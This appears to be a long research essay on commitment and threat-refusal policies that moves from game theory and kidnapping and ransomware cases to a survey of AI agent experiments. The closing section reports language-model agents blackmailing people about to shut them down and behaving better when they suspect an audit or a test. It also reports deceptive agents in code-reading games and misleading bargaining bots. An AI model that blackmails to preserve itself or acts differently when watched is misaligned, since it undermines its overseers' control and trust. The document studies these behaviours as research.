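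The two camps agree on how refusal affects a threatener that reads the refuser's policy and responds to it. They disagree about how many threateners will do so, which matters for Alice's threat if the share could be above or below 60 percent. The arguments about intelligence and evolution make a high share plausible among agents that are capable and have had time to think. They give weaker support for a high share among agents that commit while still young and ignorant, which are the ones DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo worry about.

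### When others see the commitment unclearly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the second mover's observation of the commitment is even slightly noisy. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, show why with a small game much like Bagwell's. The payoffs are in German marks, with the first mover's listed first.

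| | Second mover picks S | Second mover picks C |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover picks S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover picks C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A second mover who sees the first mover's choice does best to copy it, so the first mover picks S and gets 4.80. Now suppose that the second mover gets the wrong report one time in a hundred. If she is sure that he will pick S, she will treat a report of C as a mistake and pick S anyway. But then he would do better to pick C and get 6.40, so she can't be sure that he will pick S. The only stable outcome in which neither player randomises is the one where both pick C and he gets 3.20, the same as if she had seen nothing.

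Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ruling out randomisation. If players may randomise, there is always a stable outcome close to the one with perfect observation. In the example, the first mover picks S 99 percent of the time. The second mover always believes a report of S, and after a report of C she picks C about half the time. The first mover then averages 4.78, almost as much as he would if she saw his choice perfectly. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend this to games with any number of players. When the noise is small, at least one outcome that rational players could reach under perfect observation approximately survives, though this can fail when payoffs tie exactly.

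The same thing happens with refusals. Suppose again that one threatener in ten has already bound herself, and that the others read policies but misread one in twenty. If the readers were certain that all victims refuse, they would take any sign that a victim would pay for a misreading and threaten nobody. Each victim could then switch to paying without attracting more threats, and would lose 40 instead of 100 when facing a threatener who has already bound herself. If instead the readers were certain that all victims pay, they would take any sign of refusal for a misreading and threaten everybody, so a victim would gain nothing by refusing. This outcome is stable, and each victim loses 40.

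In another stable outcome, which involves some randomness, about 97 percent of victims refuse and readers threaten one in five of those who look soft. Most victims who look soft are refusers whose policies were misread, which is why readers are indifferent between threatening them and leaving them alone. Victims lose 10.9 on average, compared with 10 if readers never made mistakes. So a few reading errors add little to a refuser's losses, as long as readers still expect some of the policies that look soft to be soft.

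Huck and Müller tested which of the two predictions people follow. Students in Berlin played the game in the table for money, against a different opponent each round, with reports that were wrong 0, 1 or 10 percent of the time. In the first round, wrong reports seemed to weaken the first movers. Only 7 of 20 picked S when 10 percent of reports were wrong, compared with 15 of 20 when reports were always right. By the fifth round, 14 of 20 picked S at the 10 percent error rate and 19 of 20 at the 1 percent rate. In a longer session with a 10 percent error rate, 9 of 11 picked S in each of the last three rounds.

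The second movers mostly trusted the reports. When the noisy reports showed S, they answered with C only 16 times out of 212, and the first movers learned to rely on this. The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens, but its conditions favour commitment, because an opponent who ignores a report loses a mark or two and can learn from it in the next round, whereas an extortionist with a single large target gets no practice rounds.

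Reading a policy may also take resources. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, such as firms choosing how much to produce, a commitment is worth no more than an invisible one if the other side has to pay even a small amount to see it. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay, so nobody checks the leader, who then has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

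Refusal seems to survive this problem better. Suppose one threatener in ten has already committed herself, and the others can pay 2 to read a victim's policy. In one stable outcome, 19 victims in 20 refuse, and one in six of the other threateners pays to read. Those who read find a victim willing to pay 40 just often enough to cover the cost of reading. If more victims gave in, more threateners would read policies, and giving in would stop being worthwhile. Refusers lose 10 on average, the same as when reading is free. So refusal can work when only some threateners read policies, as long as enough do to deter other victims from giving in.

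### When the victim can't see the demand clearly

A refuser also has to recognise what it is refusing. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) considers a claimant who takes a share of a disputed resource and a responder who sees the claim only roughly before accepting it or fighting. For example, one state builds on a contested island, and another has to judge whether the buildings are civilian or military.

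In Wolitzky's model, the claimant can claim more than the whole amount being shared, which would leave the responder worse off accepting than fighting. In every stable outcome in which the responder ever accepts, she claims exactly the whole amount, and he fights some of the time, because she would claim more if he always accepted. He fights whenever her claim looks bigger than some cutoff, so he sometimes fights only because he misperceived the claim. If his errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the total, they fight about 4.5 percent of the time, and if the standard deviation is half the total, about 30 percent. The claimant can't prevent these fights by saying that her claim is modest, because she would say the same about a greedy one.

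If the same two parties meet repeatedly, the responder can keep the claimant from claiming everything, provided that both see the same signal. He fights whenever the signal passes an agreed threshold. If he ever fails to, the two sides may end up in permanent conflict, which gives him a reason to fight each time. If only he sees the signal, the claimant can't tell whether he has failed to fight when he should have, and for a wide range of strategies he can't stop her from claiming everything.

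An agent that refuses whatever its own classifier counts as exploitation is in a similar position if others can't see how the classifier judged their offer. A threatener can learn that the agent refuses exploitation without learning whether her demand will count, and someone making an honest offer might start a fight. Publishing the classifier would fix this, but it would also help an adversary search for demands that get past it.

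When both sides make claims in turn, Wolitzky finds that a bargainer does better if the other side sees her claims clearly and she sees theirs unclearly. His example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a chief executive known to be too busy to read counteroffers. Schelling had already observed that someone known to be unreachable can't be deterred from committing by news of the other side's commitment. This supports DiGiovanni's suspicion that some threateners will prefer not to read their victims' policies, though refusing to read works only if the victims know about it.

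### Whether the policy on display is the one that runs

If Alice reads a program that refuses to pay, she knows what it does but not whether it will make the decision when she threatens its owner. He could show her one program and run another, replace the program once the threat arrives, or overrule it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a driver who throws away his steering wheel but has a friend ready to fit a new one at the last moment. Testing a copy on invented threats has a further weakness, because the program may be able to tell them from real ones.

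DiGiovanni raises the related doubt that others may not believe an agent that claims to be updateless. In nearly all other decisions, agents do well to act on everything they know. An updateless agent says it will ignore what it knows when somebody threatens it, which is when doing so could hurt it most.

A displayed refusal can deter Alice even if she isn't certain it is genuine. If it is genuine with probability *g* and anyone faking would pay 40, threatening its owner earns her 40 − 60*g* on average, so she won't make the threat if *g* is more than two thirds. If fakers would pay almost 100, she won't make the threat if *g* is more than five sixths.

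The same calculation shows why weak proof is a problem for honest refusers. While most displays are genuine, fakers are protected without having to refuse anything, so more victims have a reason to fake. Once more than a third of displays are false, Alice starts making threats again, and the honest refusers lose 100 each. They therefore have the most to gain from proof that is hard to forge, such as an outside party that checks which program is running and controls any change to it. But then Alice has to trust the outside party, and the victim has to be unable to bribe it, as Schelling's house buyer might have been tempted to bribe the person he bet with.

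### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Governments have announced refusals for decades, in much messier conditions than these. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy to March 1973, when terrorists took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists had already committed themselves when they learned of the refusal from the broadcast, and hours later they murdered both men and a Belgian official.

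In later cases the kidnappers could have known about the policy in advance, but Jenkins gives three reasons why it might still not deter them. They may not have heard of it. They may not believe it, since in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran in the hope that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. They may also expect to gain from someone else, because other governments have made concessions to free Americans and the American government lets families and companies pay.

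Jenkins considers the most important reason to be that kidnappers may not care whether Washington pays. A kidnapping can still be worthwhile for publicity, for protection from bombing or for a demand aimed at another government. The terrorist group ISIS killed hostages partly to impress its supporters. Such a group gains from the killing itself, so its demand isn't strictly a threat, and refusing to pay removes only one of its motives.

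Kidnapping figures are hard to interpret. Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year, with no clear pattern after the policy began. Americans were the most frequent victims. Britons, whose government also refuses to pay, came second with 149. France and Germany, which many people believe pay ransoms, had 143 and 108. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

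This comparison can't show the policy's effect, because countries differ in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places and in how much kidnappers want to hurt them. Most kidnappers also seem to take whoever is available. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, instead put countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and modelled how the number of kidnappings changed over time. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and between 26 and 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013.

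Sandler accepts that the United States had the most kidnapping victims of any country, with 84 since 2001 by his team's count. In the university's press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), he argues that there would have been many more if the country had paid ransoms. Both can be true, since refusing to pay can reduce the number of kidnappings and still leave Americans at the top of the list. Jenkins, who is sceptical about deterrence, thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing them prevents it.

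Even a clear link between concessions and later kidnappings wouldn't prove that kidnappers read policies. A ransom also pays for weapons and men, so a group that has just received one can kidnap more people whether or not it expects another. A separate analysis, *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), covers 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. It finds that the share of events that ended in successful negotiation affected later terrorism, but not proportionally, so a rise in concessions may matter more from some starting levels than from others.

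Refusing to pay ransom makes hostages less likely to go free. New America reports that 81 percent of hostages from European Union countries held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with 25 percent of Americans and 33 percent of Britons. Some of the difference may reflect the groups' particular hatred of the United States. Still, the policy harms the people whom kidnappers take anyway, while protecting those who would otherwise have been taken next. A government can keep to such a policy more easily than a victim deciding for himself.

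A refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas started kidnapping company executives instead. According to Jenkins, their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The guerrillas saw the refusal and responded to it, as the theory requires, but the result was worse for everyone who still paid.

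### Bans on paying

A law against paying ransoms could stop victims from secretly giving in. If the penalty is big enough, each victim refuses out of self-interest, and extortionists can learn this from the law without reading anybody's policy. Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments for a time, but with "little apparent effect", according to Jenkins.

The likely reason, he suggests, is that families who want a relative back may negotiate in secret, and few prosecutors want to charge them. When people evade a ban, it raises the refusal rate by less than it appears to. It also hides the true rate from the public, but not from the kidnappers, who know who paid them. The United States never banned private payments, and ransoms there are routine in ordinary kidnappings, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins thinks that arresting kidnappers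 and breaking up their groups has mattered more everywhere than any policy on concessions.

In the model, arrests deter threats by raising the threatener's costs. If a refused threat cost Alice 60 instead of 20, threats would become unprofitable once two in five victims refused, instead of two in three. If every threat, refused or not, also carried a high enough risk of prison, she would stop making threats even if every victim paid.

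A refusal rate of 72 percent, the share of Dutch ransomware victims who refused to pay, would be enough to stop Alice. It may not stop ransomware gangs, who lose only the effort of breaking in when a victim refuses. If the other 28 percent each paid €35,000, about the median, an attack would bring in about €9,800 on average, and the gangs would carry on as long as attacks cost them less than that. If payments stayed at €35,000, a ban would have to push the share of victims who pay below 3 percent to stop attacks that cost €1,000 each.

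A ban on ransomware payments would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on kidnap ransoms, since companies keep accounts and judges would have less sympathy for them than for families. It would also face the Argentine problem. If it covered only public bodies, or only one country, gangs that knew the law could turn to victims outside it. Gangs that break into whatever network they can wouldn't respond to the law until they had a victim, which would then have to refuse with its files already locked.

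## What present AI agents do with threats and commitments

Experiments with language models come closer than kidnapping and ransomware cases to showing what happens when one agent reads another's policy exactly. An experimenter can write an agent's instructions, show them to another agent and run the same encounter twenty times, whereas kidnappers and ransomware gangs learn about refusals from news reports, rumours and their own failures. Most experiments so far cover only one step of the argument, and some use old models.

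### Treating a worthless target like a real one

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the agent gives in to threats against that goal as often as it gives in to real ones. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get language models to do this. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is that the company will pay to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and the surrogate threat is that it will burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

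In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial because they already treated real and surrogate threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the models' behaviour varied more, so the results don't show how readily these models give in by default. The researchers then sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared four methods.

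1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and gives examples of the different kinds of threat.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, teaches the model to respond to a surrogate threat as it responded to the matching real one.
3. Scaffolding, which is ordinary code that calls the model several times, splits the task into three. One call checks for a surrogate threat, another rewrites it as the real threat, and a third decides whether to give in.
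4. The scaffolding stays the same, but a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

The third call receives only the rewritten threat. A model told that the threatener would merely burn money might not give in.

| | Surrogate threats treated like real ones | Change in behaviour when money burns without any threat | Effect on tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much less closely than with the other methods | A little over 5 points if the model reasons first, over 10 if not | Large drop for some models |
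| Fine-tuning | Most closely | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Scaffolding | Almost as closely | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

The middle column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was threatening the agent. An agent that had come to care about banknotes in general might campaign against an art installation that burns them. Scaffolding mostly avoids this side effect because it passes questions without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged. The prompt also changed how models responded to real threats. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse at the ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores.

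Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, on about 70 of the scenarios, and tested it on the rest. Training it on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the scaffolding produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers report this problem only for GPT-3.5. Across the models they tested, scaffolding matched the responses to real threats much more closely than the prompt did.

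How close the match has to be depends on the threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues measure the average squared difference in how often a model gives in to the two threats, and a value of 0.001 corresponds to about three percentage points. If the model gave in three points less often to the threat against the victims' block of stone, Alice would go back to the real threat, which costs her 20 to carry out, unless destroying the stone cost her less than about 16. In the 101 scenarios both threats cost the threatener the same, so any shortfall would favour the real one. A threatener with a copy of the agent could try both on it and use whichever works better.

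The experiment tests only the target's half of the idea. The threatener is a character in the text, so nobody knows whether a real one would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and redirect her threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that many threats have no neat surrogate. For example, the target of a negative advertising campaign can run its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be.

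### Looking for commitments that rule out softer conflict

A model could also do harm by making a commitment, or advising someone else to make one, that rules out a safe Pareto improvement later. For example, a model might advise a client to bind its successor to demand 60 percent of a resource with no exceptions, without mentioning a renegotiation clause. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out how often models make mistakes like this.

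Its planned tests cover several kinds of failure. A model might endorse such a commitment, including when a user asks for it, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. It might misunderstand these agreements, be overconfident about unsettled theory, or make a high-stakes decision without looking for information it had time to find. The Center plans to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then use simulated worlds such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

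Work on testing AI agents for behavior and reasoning incompatible with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) has barely begun. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow, some next steps and a rough idea of what counts as a clear mistake. The code is in a private repository, and the Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't published any failure rates. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center calls DiGiovanni's guide a brief report on initial work and says that very limited capacity is holding the research back.

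The Center looks for clear mistakes because a firm commitment is sometimes the right choice, and a model trained to avoid commitments in general might put off useful ones. It thinks clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. Its only finding so far on models' reasoning in this area is anecdotal. Its researchers say current models are mostly poor at thinking about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

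### Threatening under the risk of an audit

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues reported that language models acting as agents in simulated companies sometimes blackmailed the people who were about to shut them down. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* follows this up with three models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1. The models' instructions gave the probability of an audit as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. The models also referred to the probability more in their written reasoning as it rose.

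This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing how a threatener responds to a policy it has been told about, but the policy belongs to an overseer, not the victim. An audit punishes the threatener, as an arrest punishes a kidnapper, whereas a victim's refusal takes away the gain. If Alice expected 16 from each threat and an audit would cost her 100, she would stop once the probability of an audit passed 16 percent, even if every victim still paid. A model might respond to the probability of an audit and still threaten a victim who never pays.

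The models may also have been responding to something other than the risk. When the researchers told them that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did under a high probability of an audit, so the mention of an audit may work mainly as a sign that somebody is watching. R1 improved only partly. Opus 4 hardly changed, so this explanation fits it less well.

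The researchers told models that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other copies of the agent would be shut down. The models generally acknowledged these consequences in their reasoning but were not reliably deterred by them. The risk that the threatener itself might be caught does seem to have mattered.

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025. It now thinks they misbehaved in tests like these largely because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and didn't teach them how to act as agents with tools. Models that have been taught this might rarely make threats at any audit probability, and the same experiment would then reveal little about deterrence.

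### Reading another agent's program

An extortionist can use a readable policy only if she understands it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Because the models might recognize famous strategies, the researchers also tested them on code with identifying comments and names removed. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Most models did much better when they could reason before answering. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from 49 to 80 percent on the original code.

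These models could therefore read short programs fairly well in 2025. But predicting whether a program will be friendly to a friendly opponent is easier than finding the largest demand it will accept. All the models were also noticeably worse at reading programs that use random numbers, which an agent needs if it accepts unfair demands only some of the time. A reader who can run the program many times doesn't have this difficulty.

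Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the Kimi K2 model write programs that played against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The programs could inspect each other's code as they ran. Each pairing went through ten rounds of rewriting, and before each rewrite the model saw its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

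The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it would help. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much more than those opponents. This suggests that deception gains little when the other side can read the code and respond in the next round, but a single decisive encounter has no next round. The experiment also didn't bind agents to their programs, so it doesn't show what happens when a program is a commitment.

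### Knowing the other side's limit

Reading the victim's threshold raised Alice's average gain from 16 to 50. In bargaining experiments, language models have done worse when they had this kind of information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer a highest one, and there was always room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

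The study covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. When the buyer and seller knew each other's limits, they split the gains roughly evenly. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the seller got 28 to 42 percent of the gains. When only the buyer did, the buyer got 32 to 37 percent. Standard theory predicts that the informed side gets most of the gains.

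According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side moved towards it. The informed agents tried to mislead, but this didn't get them better deals. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A language model that judged the conversations scored the informed agents' honesty at around 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

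This is weak evidence against the idea that a readable threshold invites exploitation. An informed seller in this game can't bind itself to a price, and most of the advantage in the theory comes from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller also knows only the most a buyer could profitably pay, not what that buyer will agree to. And the models hadn't trained for the task. After training to maximise profit, they became better bargainers and less honest. When both sides trained together, they bargained aggressively, which favoured sellers and left less for the two sides combined. Current models seem to lack the skill to use a known limit, but they can learn it through training.

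*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf against a scripted counterparty. If the agent reveals the worst price it would accept, the script offers exactly that price and won't move. If the agent reveals only a weakness, such as a deadline, the script still gives up at most half of the gains above that price. Because the script always behaves the same way, researchers can replay a negotiation without the revealing sentence and measure how much the sentence hurt the agent's result. The script is deliberately harsher than current models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, according to a finding the paper cites.

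### Commitments that need everyone's consent

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make binding commitments. They used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, rather than language models. At each step, every agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out the plans. If anyone declines, they all choose freely.

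If two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma both plan to cooperate, each can commit safely, because the plans bind both of them or neither. An agent that plans to defect while the other cooperates gains nothing, because the other declines to commit. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation stable. Their agents also learn how their own announcements affect whether others commit. Across several games of this type, they earned more than agents trained with other methods, including some that used payments or a mediator.

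The same rule, that a commitment binds only if both players agree, prevents a commitment race. In Chicken, a driver can propose that she drive on while the other swerves, but if he declines, they play ordinary Chicken. Alice's threat, by contrast, binds her whether or not the victim agrees. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use commitments to cooperate when nobody can commit alone, but it does not show what they would learn if they could commit alone.

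### Steps that still need an experiment

None of these experiments has a model decide whether to threaten someone after reading that person's policy. Such a test could be built, since some models can read short programs and some have made threats in simulated companies. An experimenter could show a model the programs of several potential victims, some that always pay and some that never do, and record which ones it threatens. To test whether a policy of refusing must be seen to deter threats, the experimenter could hide the programs in half the runs, or let the model commit before it reads them.

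In one condition of the bargaining task in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a verifier confirms that some price would suit both sides but keeps their limits secret. An experiment on threats could use a similar verifier to confirm that a victim never pays, while keeping the rest of the victim's policy secret. If the verifier were sometimes wrong, the experiment would show how a model in the threatener's place treats a refusal that may be fake.

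None of these experiments lets two models each lock in a demand before seeing what the other has done. Such a game would be inexpensive to run, though models trained on human writing may well commit to about half, as the laboratory subjects who divided 12 euros mostly did. A harder test would use a case with two plausible fair divisions, such as dividing the 100 units of computing power when one side can use only 50. Each model would have time to settle on a principle before learning which side it is on or whom it will meet.
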